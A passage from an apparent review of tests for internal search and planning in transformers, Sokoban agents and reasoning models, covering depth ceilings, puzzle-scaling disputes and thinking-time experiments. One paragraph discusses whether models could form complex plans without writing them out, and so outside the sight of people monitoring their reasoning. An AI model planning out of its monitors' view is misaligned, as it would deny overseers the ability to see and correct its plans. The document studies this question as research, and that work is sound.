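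The small transformer had a skill of 1.00 at m = 3 with up to five branches, and about 0 at m = 4. Widening it or giving it 16 or 32 layers made no difference at m = 4. Given these results, the complete failure that Bachmann and Nagarajan saw is also less surprising, since one of their main comparisons used branches of four nodes. Graph size was not the obstacle for the larger models. GPT-4o failed on graphs with two branches of six nodes (13 nodes in total) but solved graphs with ten branches of three nodes (31 in total).

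The networks learned in two stages. They first learned to name any neighbor of the source, which raised accuracy to 1/k. Then they either jumped abruptly to almost perfect accuracy or began to memorize the training graphs while still guessing on new ones. One would expect an abrupt jump from an all-or-nothing signal.

The detailed results are more irregular than the table suggests. At m = 5, GPT-4o was almost perfect with 2, 3, 5 and 10 branches but no better than guessing with 4. Qwen3-32B solved m = 5 with 4 and 5 branches but not with 2, 3 or 10, and Qwen3-8B solved m = 4 with every number of branches except 2. If these models had run out of computation, extra branches should have lowered their accuracy, or at least not raised it. These scattered failures look more like training runs in which the model happened not to learn the strategy.

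The depths in the table are also rough. The amount of training data varied a thousandfold, and Xu and colleagues concede that more data might raise the limits. The significance threshold misses weak abilities. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-5.4 met the threshold only up to m = 5, but at m = 6 its skill was still between 0.10 and 0.23 for every number of branches. That is about 207 correct answers out of 500, compared with about 138 from guessing.

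### Finding a strategy and carrying it out

No model did better than guessing when trained directly on graphs that required six steps (m = 6). When trained only on five-step graphs (m = 5), however, models did better than guessing at depths of six to eight, according to the paper's summary, though its detailed account of GPT-4o implies a limit of nine.

Errors at these greater depths can show whether a network has identified the correct branch. Suppose a network has learned on graphs with m = 3 to take two steps back from the target. On a branch of four nodes, it will stop one node short and name the second node of the correct branch, while a network that guesses will usually name the first node of a wrong branch. When Xu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B beyond its training depth, 95% of its errors were on the correct branch. Such answers count as wrong, so skill can fall well below zero,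 and a tester who records only accuracy would rank the model below one that guesses, even though it has identified the branch.

As a control, Xu and colleagues trained the models to write out the path from the target backward before answering. The fine-tuned language models then solved graphs with m = 20, the deepest tried, after only about 20 training updates. The researchers also taught the small transformer to write the path, then gradually deleted the written steps from its training answers. It eventually solved m = 6 with two branches without writing anything, twice the depth it had reached by direct training. With three or more branches, it got no deeper than m = 3 with this method. Xu and colleagues attribute that failure to the network's limited capacity. But capacity may not be the whole explanation, because the six-layer network of Saparov and colleagues handled much deeper problems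 with far more data and a less restricted form of attention.

A depth ceiling can therefore result from how the network was trained rather than from a limit on what it can compute. If accuracy collapses at m = 4, the tester can't conclude that the network has too few layers to go deeper. Retraining the same architecture on a mixture of depths would help separate the two causes, but testers can rarely do this with a finished commercial model.

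Xu and colleagues conclude from these ceilings that if language models can't plan deeply without writing, people who monitor their written reasoning will see any complex plan. This inference would be weaker if ordinary training resembled the mixture of depths that worked for Saparov and colleagues. Ordinary text does contain problems of many depths, but the pretrained models in the table learned from such text and still reached depths of only 3 to 7.

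### How far a stack of layers could look

One might expect a network to look ahead at most one step per layer. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, prove that a much longer reach is possible. For any number of layers L of at least 3, they construct a transformer with a look-ahead horizon of

1 + 2^(L−3)

steps. Four layers give a horizon of 3, six layers give 9 and eight layers give 33.

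The construction merges short paths into longer ones. If A reaches B within r steps and B reaches C within r steps, then A reaches C within 2r steps. The first layer records the two ends of every link, and the second collects the nodes within one step of each node. Each of the next L − 3 layers doubles that distance, so it reaches 2^(L−3). The last layer finds the neighbors of the current node that can reach the target within this distance and moves to one of them. This move accounts for the extra 1 in the formula.

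The theorem establishes what a network can do with suitable weights, which Ma and Sojoudi set by hand. Their network is as wide as the number of nodes requires, and every item in the input can use information from every other item, whereas in most language models an item can use information only from earlier ones. The network writes its route one node at a time, looking ahead before each move only to check whether the target is within range, so the route may not be the shortest. Ma and Sojoudi also prove that training can produce a graph-searching network, but only for a two-layer network without the extended look-ahead, trained on carefully arranged data.

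The formula is also not an upper limit. The six-layer network of Saparov and colleagues handled lookaheads of up to 20, well beyond the 9 that the formula gives for six layers, and they found a similar merging of paths in its internal computation. But the eight-layer transformer of Xu and colleagues stopped at a depth of 3, although a suitably built eight-layer network could reach 33. The number of layers is therefore a poor predictor of the depth at which accuracy will collapse. A tester who expects the two to be equal could mistake path merging for a shortcut, or poor training for a lack of layers.

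Merging paths in this way requires every node and link to be in the input. In Sokoban or chess, the input shows only the current position and a solver has to generate the later ones, so the theorem gives no reason to expect the same exponential reach there.

### Whether tracing a path backward is search

Search requires comparing candidate plans. Going back from 8 to 1 to 5 requires no comparison, because each node on the way has only one link that leads onward. By the definitions used here, a network that traces the path backward is following a heuristic policy, even though its rule works on any star graph and takes more steps on a deeper one.

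Some of the successful networks probably trace backward from the target. The errors on the correct branch suggest this, and Xu and colleagues also found that when there were several branches, the small transformer's attention moved along the correct one from the target toward the source. A network that traces backward can pass the star-graph test at one depth and fail at a greater one without searching, which is the same pattern a search with a limited budget would produce. The test measures how many dependent lookups a network can chain together. Path merging can more reasonably be called search, because the network works out what each neighbor of the source can reach and then selects among the neighbors.

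A small change to the graph would make the test more specific. Suppose all links point away from the source, and the tester adds two nodes, 10 and 11, with links from 11 to 10 and from 10 to 1. A solver working backward from 8 now reaches 1 and can continue to 5 or 10. It has to follow both routes and reject the one that never reaches 7. A solver working forward from 7 never reaches the new nodes. If the extra nodes reduce accuracy more than the same number of unconnected nodes do, the network is probably working backward. If the network still succeeds when both backward routes run for several steps, it must be doing something closer to search.

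### More boxes in Sokoban

Sokoban has no parameter that sets depth exactly, so testers have changed the size of the problem. Guez and colleagues trained their agents on levels with four boxes and then added boxes without enlarging the board. With seven boxes, DRC(3,3) lost 3.5% of its performance and still solved more than 90% of the levels, while the smaller DRC(1,1) lost 18.5%. For comparison, Guez and colleagues cite a 34% loss for an earlier agent by Racanière and colleagues (2017), which simulated future moves with a learned model of the game.

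The comparison casts doubt on treating success with extra boxes as a behavioral signature of search. The agent known to use simulated futures did worst, while the DRC, which has no built-in simulation, did best. A large drop in performance is also weak evidence against search, because an agent can simulate futures and still choose badly. Its learned model may become inaccurate on crowded boards, or the simulated futures may be too short. When Guez and colleagues retrained the simulating agent, each simulated future lasted 15 steps, while the median solution of an ordinary four-box level takes about 30, according to Taufeeque and colleagues.

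The small drop for DRC(3,3) is not strong evidence for search either. Seven boxes make a level longer and more crowded, but not necessarily deeper. If the boxes don't get in each other's way, an agent can deal with them one at a time, using rules it learned on levels with four. The DRC applies the same calculation at every square, so it can use a rule for pushing one box wherever another box appears.

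The gap between the two DRC networks could also come from how far information travels. Apart from the pooled summary, information can cross nine squares per move in DRC(3,3) but only one in DRC(1,1). The smaller network may fail because it has not yet connected a box to a distant target, regardless of how it chooses routes.

Guez and colleagues also compared different ways of arranging nine layers. DRC(9,1), which has nine different layers and no repetition, learned more slowly at first than DRC(3,3) but eventually solved more of the medium levels, 94% against 91.5%. Repeating a single layer nine times did worse than both. Repetition should help a network that reuses one search routine, so the success of DRC(9,1) suggests that the number of layers and weights explains much of the advantage.

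### Fewer training levels

DRC(3,3), the larger network, also did better than DRC(1,1) on new levels when Guez and colleagues trained both on 1,000 or 900,000 levels instead of 10,000. The results were very similar in Boxworld, a puzzle about opening boxes in the right order to collect keys.

Networks trained on only 1,000 levels did worse even on those levels. If they had simply been memorizing, they should have done better, since fewer levels are easier to memorize. Guez and colleagues suggest that a large set contains enough easy levels for an agent to earn its first rewards and work up to harder ones, much as shallow graphs may have helped the transformers. A low score after training on a small set may therefore mean that the agent never found a good strategy to generalize.

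They also trained both networks to imitate an expert player, which removes the need to discover rewards. DRC(3,3) again generalized better, although the two networks made similar numbers of errors on small training sets. Better exploration during training therefore does not fully explain the advantage. But the advantage could come from a design that favors general rules of any kind, including rules that don't compare possible futures.

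### Larger Sokoban levels

The DRC's recurrent part can run on larger boards, but its output layer accepts only a 10-by-10 grid. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the output layer with simple readouts that predict the next action from the memory at each square, and combined these predictions across the board. They adjusted the combination on 3,000 ordinary levels to match the original output layer, and left the recurrent part unchanged.

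They then tried the modified network on levels from a public collection and allowed 1,000 moves instead of the usual 120.

| Size of level | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within the original limits | 221 of 486 | 45% |
| One side longer than 10 | 38 of 203 | 19% |
| Both sides longer than 10 | 64 of 484 | 13% |

The largest levels that the network solved had three to four times the area and number of boxes of its training levels. Neither a table of memorized positions nor rules tied to particular places on a 10-by-10 board could produce this result. Rules about local arrangements of boxes and walls could still explain it, since they work on a board of any size. The decline from 45% to 13% is hard to interpret because larger levels may differ in difficulty as well as size. Some failures may come from the new readouts, which matched the original output layer imperfectly even on ordinary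 levels, with an accuracy of 78% on the medium set.

Taufeeque and colleagues then ran a more controlled test, using square levels that each contain one long zig-zag route. These levels are straightforward, so they test length far more than depth. The network solved every level up to 15 by 15 but failed at 16 by 16 and above, no matter how many thinking steps it was given.

The network's representation of the route may fade or become distorted over distances it never met in training. This is a more likely cause of the failure than limited reach or board size. If the route fills a 16-by-16 board, with a wall between successive passes, it is roughly 100 squares long. Information that travels nine squares per time step would cover this distance in about a dozen thinking steps. Board size alone doesn't explain the failure either, since the network solved a 13-by-17 level and others with a larger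 area than 16 by 16.

A tester could check this by surrounding a solvable 15-by-15 level with extra wall, which enlarges the board without changing the route. Whatever the cause, a search that could continue as long as necessary would have solved the larger levels with enough thinking steps, so the failure counts as evidence against that kind of search. It is little evidence about whether the network compares alternatives on levels of ordinary size.

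### Shortcuts in generated problems

Programs generate most of the problems in these experiments, and a generator can fill a test with easy cases without anyone noticing. Saparov and colleagues showed this by also training a network on graphs with randomly placed links. Most such graphs have a lookahead of only 1 or 2, and greater lookaheads become exponentially rarer. The network had low accuracy at a lookahead of 5, even though its training data included some graphs that deep. Its average score on random graphs would have hidden this weakness, because few of them require looking far ahead.

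Filtering out easy problems can introduce a different bias. Guez and colleagues built their medium Sokoban set from levels that a version of DRC(1,1), with its memory erased at every time step, had failed to solve in ten attempts. This makes the levels harder on average, but it also selects for the particular weaknesses of a small network. When DRC(3,3) outperforms DRC(1,1) on these levels, some of the gap may come from this selection. A fairer selection would use a measure that doesn't depend on either network, such as the number of positions a standard search program examines before finding a solution.

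## Depth tests on models that write out their reasoning

When a language model writes out its reasoning, the number of layers no longer limits how far ahead it can look, so if its accuracy still collapses beyond some problem size, something else must be the cause. The most disputed test of this kind is in *The Illusion of Thinking*, which researchers at Apple published in June 2025 and later revised in response to critics. Much of the dispute is about whether the paper's puzzles required search at all.

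### Four puzzles of adjustable size

The Apple researchers chose four puzzles whose size, N, they could increase without changing the rules: Tower of Hanoi, Checkers Jumping, Blocks World and River Crossing. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges N blocks on three stacks and may move only the top block of a stack. In River Crossing, N actors and their N agents cross a river in a boat that holds two people, or three in the larger puzzles. No actor may be with another actor's agent, on a bank or in the boat, unless the actor's own agent is also there.

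The main comparison paired models that write long reasoning with closely related models that do not: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and DeepSeek R1 with DeepSeek V3. Each model made 25 attempts at each size, of up to 64,000 tokens each. A simulator replayed the moves, and any illegal move meant failure. Solutions did not have to be the shortest possible.

On small puzzles, the models without written reasoning did at least as well as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large puzzles, the accuracy of both fell to zero, though the reasoning models reached zero at larger sizes. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks.

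The researchers attributed the poor showing on small puzzles to "overthinking", because the models often found a correct solution early and then kept exploring wrong ones. They concluded from the advantage on medium puzzles that long reasoning has some use, and from the collapse that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalize.

They also counted the tokens the models used for reasoning. The count rose with puzzle size, then fell near the size at which accuracy collapsed, although the models were mostly far below the token limit. The drop was steepest in OpenAI's o3-mini and milder in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers took the drop as a sign of a fundamental limit on how reasoning scales with difficulty.

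### Output limits and impossible crossings

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the collapse on the design of the experiment. Lawsen supplied the main idea for the comment, a short preprint, and ran the experiments, but credits the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing. In a footnote, Lawsen says Claude deserved to be first author but that the preprint server's rules forbid it. Lawsen has since corrected the comment, so its objections need checking one by one.

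One objection is that the models hit their output token limit. At about 10 tokens per move, a full solution for N disks takes roughly 10(2^N − 1) tokens. Twelve disks need about 41,000 tokens, which is within the limit, and thirteen need about 82,000, which is over it. But most models collapsed before nine disks, and eight disks need only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen concedes that these failures came well below the limit and suggests that the models stopped before they had to, citing an output in which a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long.

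The revised *The Illusion of Thinking* drops the puzzles with more than 12 disks and reports where the first mistake occurred. With eight disks, the first mistake typically came around move 40 of 255. A model that stopped on purpose would leave a correct but unfinished list of moves, so early mistakes count against Lawsen's explanation.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the objection in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time and started each new request from the position it had reached. They tried 3 to 10 disks, with 10 attempts at each size. No single answer had to be long, yet the model still failed consistently with about eight or more disks. Output limits therefore cannot be the whole explanation, at least for this model.

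Lawsen's objection to River Crossing was more serious. With a three-person boat, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, so a model that recognized this would still have scored zero. The Apple researchers removed those sizes but replied that most models had already failed at three pairs, where the puzzle takes only 11 crossings.

The replication did not reproduce that early failure. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with any that used a two-person boat. It also solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-person boat. This suggests that the poor River Crossing results were specific to the models the Apple team had tested.

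### Knowing a rule and carrying it out

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which has 32,767 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen calls these tests preliminary and says there were too few trials for firm statistics.

The objection is to the claim that the models did not understand the solution. The Apple researchers replied that programs for these puzzles are well known and probably appear in the training data, so writing one may require only recall. The two positions are compatible, because a model may be able to reproduce the rule and still fail to apply it correctly 255 times in a row.

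An experiment in *The Illusion of Thinking* supports this reading for the Tower of Hanoi. The researchers put the standard recursive algorithm in the prompt, and the models' accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. They reported the same result for Checkers Jumping and concluded that the models had trouble executing steps, not just finding a strategy. But the pseudocode for Checkers Jumping tells the solver to try every legal move and back up from dead ends. A model that follows it is searching, and may have to examine many more positions than the solution contains. The Checkers result therefore doesn't show whether the models failed at executing steps or at searching.

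The researchers also tested whether choosing tokens at random caused the failures. DeepSeek R1 collapsed at eight disks without random sampling, but still solved 18.2% of attempts at that size with it. This rules out random sampling as the main cause. It does not rule out the accumulation of small errors inside the model, which Raju and Netrapalli believe causes the same collapse.

### Why the Tower of Hanoi does not require search

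A solver can complete the Tower of Hanoi by alternating two kinds of move. On odd-numbered moves, it moves the smallest disk one peg along in a fixed cycle. On even-numbered moves, it makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is. The smallest disk goes first to the target peg if the number of disks is odd, and to the spare peg if it is even.

In the three-disk Tower of Hanoi, with the disks numbered from the smallest, the disks move in the order 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1. Each move depends on the current position and on whether the move number is odd or even, so the solver never has to predict where two different moves would lead.

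Lawsen gives the puzzle a branching factor of 1 for this reason. Most positions allow three legal moves, so the choice disappears only for a solver that has the rule. Language models have almost certainly seen the rule in training. A long correct solution or a mistake at move 40 is therefore evidence about how reliably the model executes the rule, not about whether it can compare the possible continuations.

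The Apple researchers measured difficulty by the number of moves, which Lawsen criticized as confusing length with difficulty. Their own results support his criticism, since the models solved more than half of the Tower of Hanoi puzzles that needed about 100 moves but consistently failed River Crossing puzzles that needed about 10. The researchers suggest that River Crossing examples are rarer in the training data, and they advise against comparing different puzzles by length. Their explanation would fit a heuristic policy, whose success depends on how familiar a puzzle is.

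### Blocks World and River Crossing

Blocks World offers real choices. Here is the four-block puzzle from the Apple experiment, with three places for stacks:

```
Start            Goal

                 A
                 C
B  D             B
A  C  .          D  .  .
```

A fixed rule solves it. The solver first moves everything from the left stack to the empty place on the right. It then takes the blocks in the order the goal requires, moves whatever covers each one onto the other spare stack, and puts the block in place. This takes eight moves, in the order B, A, D, A, B, A, C, A.

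The shortest solution takes seven moves. The solver puts B on top of D, moves A to the empty place, puts B on A, and then moves D, B, C and A into position. The first move covers D, even though D has to go into place before the other blocks. No other first move leads to a seven-move solution, but a solver has to look several moves ahead to see the advantage.

The simulator accepted any legal solution, so a model following the fixed rule would have passed. Lawsen quotes a version of the prompt that asked for the minimum sequence of moves and notes that finding the shortest solution is much harder in general. The prompt in the revised paper omits the word "minimum". A test of search should ask for the shortest solution and score answers accordingly. It should also use varied arrangements, because the Apple puzzles all followed one regular pattern that a model could learn.

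The small transformers that Mannem and colleagues trained give further reason for caution. The best of them did well on Blocks World puzzles larger than any in its training. The researchers trained the networks on shortest solutions found by breadth-first search, but the networks predicted one position after another without writing out alternatives. They solved no River Crossing puzzles, and the only Tower of Hanoi puzzle they solved had a single disk. The Tower result may be due to a shortage of data, since the collection contained only 42 puzzles with up to seven disks. River Crossing is harder to handle with local rules because the safety of each crossing depends on where everyone is.

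River Crossing also has many more options. With five pairs and a three-person boat, there are 175 possible first boatloads. Most are unsafe, and a solver may have to follow several of the safe ones to see which make progress.

A larger boat can remove this difficulty. If the boat holds four, two pairs can cross together and one pair can return, repeating this until everyone is across. Every actor stays with their own agent, so every crossing is safe. For 100 pairs, this takes 197 crossings and no comparison of alternatives. Gemini's success with 100 pairs is therefore evidence of good execution, much like a correct solution to a tall Tower of Hanoi.

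The smaller puzzles are more informative. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that token use was highest with four and five pairs and a three-person boat, and that the success rate was lowest with five. These puzzles need far fewer crossings than the one with 100 pairs, but they allow few safe choices along the way, so a solver that has to try alternatives should find them hard. The researchers' explanation of the peak is partly wrong. They say that puzzles with more than five pairs and a three-person boat have more solutions, but by their stated criterion those puzzles have none. Familiarity could also explain the result, because the repeating cycle for a large boat may be easier to learn from examples.

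### Reasoning effort as a signature

If a solver only executes a rule, the length of its written reasoning should be proportional to the number of moves. In the Tower of Hanoi, that length should roughly double with each added disk. If the solver searches, the length should instead be proportional to the number of positions it examines, rising as the puzzle grows until it reaches the token limit and then staying there.

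Neither prediction includes the fall in effort that the Apple researchers observed. Something must have ended the attempts early, such as a learned tendency to give up on problems that look too hard. Effort would rise and then fall in a search program that abandons unpromising problems, and also in a model that starts to carry out a rule and then cuts the answer short. The fall is therefore not evidence against search. It also doesn't establish a fundamental limit, since different training might have taught the models to continue.

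The replication found a similar fall, partly because each attempt ended at the first serious mistake. An early mistake therefore reduced the total number of tokens, even if the model had used many tokens on every request. The average number of tokens per request avoids this problem, and it also fell once the puzzle was too hard.

When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had two copies of the model take turns, token use stayed high on puzzles that the pair could not solve, so low effort was not the cause of failure in this setup. The pair did worse than a single model, struggling with as few as four disks, and often kept returning to earlier positions without making an illegal move. This repetition is some evidence against effective search, because a solver that predicted the results of its moves and remembered earlier positions could have avoided it.

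The rising part of the curve can be more useful if a tester separates a puzzle's difficulty from the length of its solution. Gemini's heavy token use on River Crossing puzzles with short solutions but tight constraints fits search better than plain execution. This evidence is limited because it comes from one model and only 10 attempts per puzzle. A stronger test would compare puzzles with solutions of equal length but different numbers of dead ends. If the model wrote more when there were more dead ends, that would suggest search, although it might also write more because it rechecked unfamiliar positions.

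Testers can also examine the candidate solutions in the written reasoning. *The Illusion of Thinking* extracted these from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning and checked them with the simulator. On medium puzzles, wrong candidates tended to come before correct ones, as they would if the model was generating and testing plans. On easy puzzles, the model often found a correct candidate and then continued to wrong ones. A solver can check a complete plan by replaying its moves, so a model that evaluated plans reliably should have stopped at the correct one. This pattern suggests that the model generated alternatives but judged them poorly. The prompt may have encouraged the pattern, because it told the models to list all the moves of any solution they explored.

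### Results from newer models

The collapse at about eight disks describes models from early 2025, and later tests have used different models and methods. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) tested 101 models on 44 kinds of generated problem, including the Tower of Hanoi. It addressed the objection about output limits by capping each puzzle's size to suit the model's token limit. A model with a 32,000-token limit, for example, received at most eight disks. Even with these caps, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 56.21% on the hardest group of tasks.

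*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) came closest to repeating the Apple experiment with newer models. It used nine puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, Checkers Jumping and River Crossing, each with five or six levels of difficulty. All the models solved the first two levels of the Tower of Hanoi, but only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved the fourth. In Checkers Jumping, some models collapsed at the second level and all had collapsed by the last two levels. GPT-5 Pro was the last to collapse. In River Crossing, only Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro were reliable at every level.

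GPT-5 Pro's results illustrate why execution and search need separate tests. The model collapsed at the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi, where a simple rule gives every move, but it did well on River Crossing and solved logical satisfiability problems up to the sixth level. Its failure on the Tower is therefore weak evidence of how well it handles competing options. Output length may also have contributed to the failure, because the researchers counted incomplete or unreadable answers as collapses.

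Utsho and colleagues argue that genuine algorithmic reasoning should decline gradually and that an abrupt collapse points to heuristics. Their own formula for success on the Tower of Hanoi undermines this argument. It uses a constant error rate per move, and under that condition even a solver that follows the correct algorithm would collapse abruptly.

Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 a logical formula with one missing term. Each term combines an on-off switch with three of 12 input bits, and the formula's output depends on whether the number of terms equal to 1 is odd or even. The prompt listed the known terms and 32 examples of inputs and outputs. To find the missing term, a model had to calculate the known terms' contribution to each example, remove it, and identify the three bits that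 explained the rest. A random guess would have a 1 in 220 chance of being right.

| Known terms | Sol, no tools | Sol, running code | Opus, no tools | Opus, running code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

The table leaves out four requests to Sol that failed because of overloaded servers.

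Koplow and colleagues use the number of known terms to measure depth. But a solver can calculate the terms' contributions in any order, so a longer list adds calculations without adding look-ahead steps that depend on one another. The number of candidates for the missing term is also 220 in every row of the table. The collapse without tools therefore shows that models of 2026 still make mistakes in long calculations, but it doesn't show how well they compare alternatives.

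The same researchers tested whether models could solve a problem without running code if the right method was in the prompt. They let two smaller Qwen3 models solve a problem with 31 known terms by running code, then gave them the next problem and told them they could no longer run anything. The successful program and its output were still in the prompt, and the models could revise their answers three times. Their accuracy stayed near chance. Similarly, the models in the Apple experiment did no better when they were shown the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi.

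## Extra thinking time in the Sokoban agent

A tester can give the solver more computation on the same problem, rather than changing the problem as depth tests do. A search can use the extra time to examine more plans or follow them further, so it should choose better actions, whereas a policy that maps each situation directly to an action has nothing left to compute. The DRC suits this test because its memory carries over between time steps, and its response to extra time is one of the main reasons researchers suspect that it plans.

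### Making the agent wait

After training, the tester freezes the network's weights so that it can't learn anything more, then loads a new level. For the first few time steps, the tester overrides the agent's choices with an action that has no effect. The network receives the same picture of the board each time, but its memory keeps changing. The agent then plays as usual, and the tester compares its success rate across levels with its rate on the same levels without the delay.

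DRC(3,3) normally completes nine layers of computation before its first move, or 63 with six thinking steps. These steps repeat the same input, which is not entirely new to the network because the board also stays the same when the agent walks into a wall.

Guez and colleagues tested five trained networks on the same 5,000 medium levels, with up to ten thinking steps. The extra time improved performance by about 5%. It did not help a simpler recurrent network, whose memory is a single list of numbers instead of a grid. If the delay had made the levels easier for some reason unrelated to the DRC's computation, the simpler network should have improved too. But this control is weak, because the simpler network may never have learned a strategy that extra time could improve. Even a larger version of it solved only 74% of unfiltered levels after a billion training steps.

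*Pacing Outside the Box* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) describes a replication with a DRC(3,3) trained for two billion steps. The agent solved 76.6% of medium levels without thinking time and about 4.7 percentage points more with six thinking steps. More steps didn't help, and beyond 16 the success rate fell slightly. The smaller DRC(1,1) also improved with thinking time, so the benefit doesn't depend on nine layers per step.

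The agent does better on average with extra thinking time, but worse on some levels. The table compares each medium level with and without six thinking steps. On solved levels, the agent earns more reward when it takes fewer steps.

| Without thinking time | With six thinking steps | Share of levels |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | Solved | 6.9% |
| Solved | Failed | 2.2% |
| Solved | Solved, more reward | 19.0% |
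| Solved | Solved, same reward | 50.2% |
| Solved | Solved, less reward | 5.3% |
| Failed | Failed | 16.5% |

A search that always kept the best plan found so far should not fail levels it had already solved when given more time, yet the DRC lost 2.2% of levels this way. On one level from a public collection, it succeeds with up to 16 thinking steps and fails with 32 or more. If thinking steps merely disturbed the agent's choices, they would rescue about as many levels as they lost, so up to roughly a third of the rescued levels could be due to chance.

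A hand-written search benefits much more from long running times than the DRC networks do. Guez and colleagues report that a tree search guided by a DRC(1,1) solved 94% of the hard levels in ten hours of evaluation. Their DRC(9,1), playing without a search program, solved 80% in under 48 minutes. Thinking steps stop helping DRC(3,3) after fewer than a hundred layers of computation, so if it does search, it soon reaches some other limit, such as the capacity of its memory.

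### How the benefit changes during training

The benefit of extra thinking time appeared within the first 70 million of the two billion training steps. At 100 million steps, the network still failed more than half of the medium levels. Bush and colleagues found that internal plans emerged in their own DRC at about the same point in training as it began to benefit from extra computation.

As training continued, the benefit of extra thinking time shrank on medium levels but not on hard ones. According to the replication paper, this may be because the medium levels become easier for the network, so it needs less time for them, and because it also learns to gain time on its own by delaying its first useful move.

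The rewards make such delays worthwhile only on some levels. Each step reduces the agent's reward by 0.1, so a six-step delay loses 0.6, while finishing a level earns a bonus of 10. By the end of training the agent solves 99.3% of unfiltered levels, so delaying on all of them would lose more reward than it gained. On a level that the agent would otherwise fail, the bonus far exceeds the penalty for the delay. Training should therefore favor an agent that delays selectively. Forced thinking steps measure only the benefit of computation beyond what the agent already gets by delaying, so a small gain from them late in training is not evidence that the network has stopped planning.

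### Placing boxes too soon

In one level, thinking time prevents the agent from making a fatal mistake with three of the boxes, A, B and C. Without thinking time, the agent first pushes C one square to the right. Then, while pushing A toward its target, it blocks B's route and can no longer solve the level. After six thinking steps, the agent moves A into place first, which leaves room for B and C.

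Across all levels, thinking time barely changes how long the agent takes to place its first three boxes. But on levels it solves only with six thinking steps, the agent places its first box about four steps earlier without thinking time than with it, and places the second and third sooner too. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that extra time steers the agent away from moves that bring immediate reward but make the level unsolvable.

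They also report that the agent places the fourth box earlier when it has thinking time. This adds little, because they selected levels that the agent fails without thinking time, and a failed run never has all four boxes in place.

The same selection could affect the result for the first box, because the agent may place a box too early in most failed runs, with or without thinking time. The 2.2% of levels that the agent solves without thinking time but fails with it would provide a control. If the agent also places its first box early in those failures, then early placement is common to failed runs in general, and the levels solved only with thinking time are weaker evidence that thinking time corrects it.

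One would expect an agent that compares possible futures to hold back an attractive push because of its later consequences. But greedy behavior does not prove that an agent looks ahead poorly. The agent earns a reward as soon as a box reaches a target and is penalized for every step, so a strategy that solves fewer levels more quickly can earn as much reward as a careful one.

### Pacing

When the agent isn't forced to wait, it often delays on its own, walking back and forth on some levels before it starts pushing boxes. If it is given thinking steps first, it goes straight to a box. The researchers call this walking "pacing" and measured it by counting cycles, which are stretches of play that return the game to an exact earlier position. A cycle makes no progress on the board and reduces the reward by 0.1 per step, so training should have eliminated it unless it had some other benefit. After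 discarding repeats, the researchers found 13,702 cycles on medium levels.

Six thinking steps at the start of a level removed about 75% of the cycles that would have begun in the first five moves. For DRC(1,1), they removed just over 60%.

Whenever the agent was about to walk a cycle of N steps, whether at the start of the level or later, the researchers also tried giving it N thinking steps instead. In 87% of cases, no cycle began on the next move, and in 82% none began during the next N moves. An agent without memory would have been just as likely to start the cycle after the pause, because the board was the same, so the change must have come from what the network computed while standing still.

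Another test would retrain the agent with a waiting action that carries a smaller penalty than an ordinary move. If the agent paces to gain computation, it should learn to wait instead.

Some cycles may have other causes. On a level built with two equally good routes, the agent took three steps to the right, returned to its starting point and went left. It had apparently begun to act on an unfinished plan and then changed it. Thinking time would also remove cycles like this by letting the agent settle on a route before it moved. On another level, the agent endlessly alternated two boxes on one target, removing each to make room for the other. It failed to coordinate the boxes and got no closer to a solution.

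A readout of the agent's internal plan improves faster during cycles than at comparable moments outside them, which suggests that many cycles help. Pacing is therefore good evidence that the agent benefits from processing the same problem repeatedly, and that it gives itself some of this extra processing. Pacing does not show that the agent compares plans, because extra computation can also improve a network that does not search.

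### Comparing thinking time with A*

If the DRC compares plans one after another, it should need more thinking time on levels with more plans to compare. The researchers estimated how much search each level requires by counting the positions expanded by A*, a program that repeatedly extends the route with the lowest sum of steps taken and estimated steps remaining. Expanding a position means generating every position one move away from it. The researchers estimated the steps remaining by adding up the distances from each box to its nearest target, ignoring walls and other boxes.

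Taufeeque and colleagues then compared the number of thinking steps the DRC needed to solve a level with two measures of difficulty, the length of the shortest solution and the number of positions that A* expanded. They report that levels needing more thinking steps tended to have longer shortest solutions, and that thinking time helped more on levels with long solutions. But the number of positions A* expanded rose only weakly and irregularly with the thinking steps needed.

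A long solution may involve few choices, as in the Sokoban corridors. A level with a shorter solution but four crowded boxes can force A* to expand many more positions, because its distance estimate ignores blocked routes and may assign two boxes to the same target. If a network's thinking time depends on solution length and hardly at all on the number of alternatives, the network looks more like it is tracing long routes than comparing many routes in turn.

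The size of the computation also counts against a simple tree search. Six thinking steps multiply the computation before the first move by seven. For a search that tries every sequence of moves with four options per step, the budget formula gives

log₄(7) ≈ 1.4

extra moves of look-ahead. That is hardly enough to bring much longer solutions within reach.

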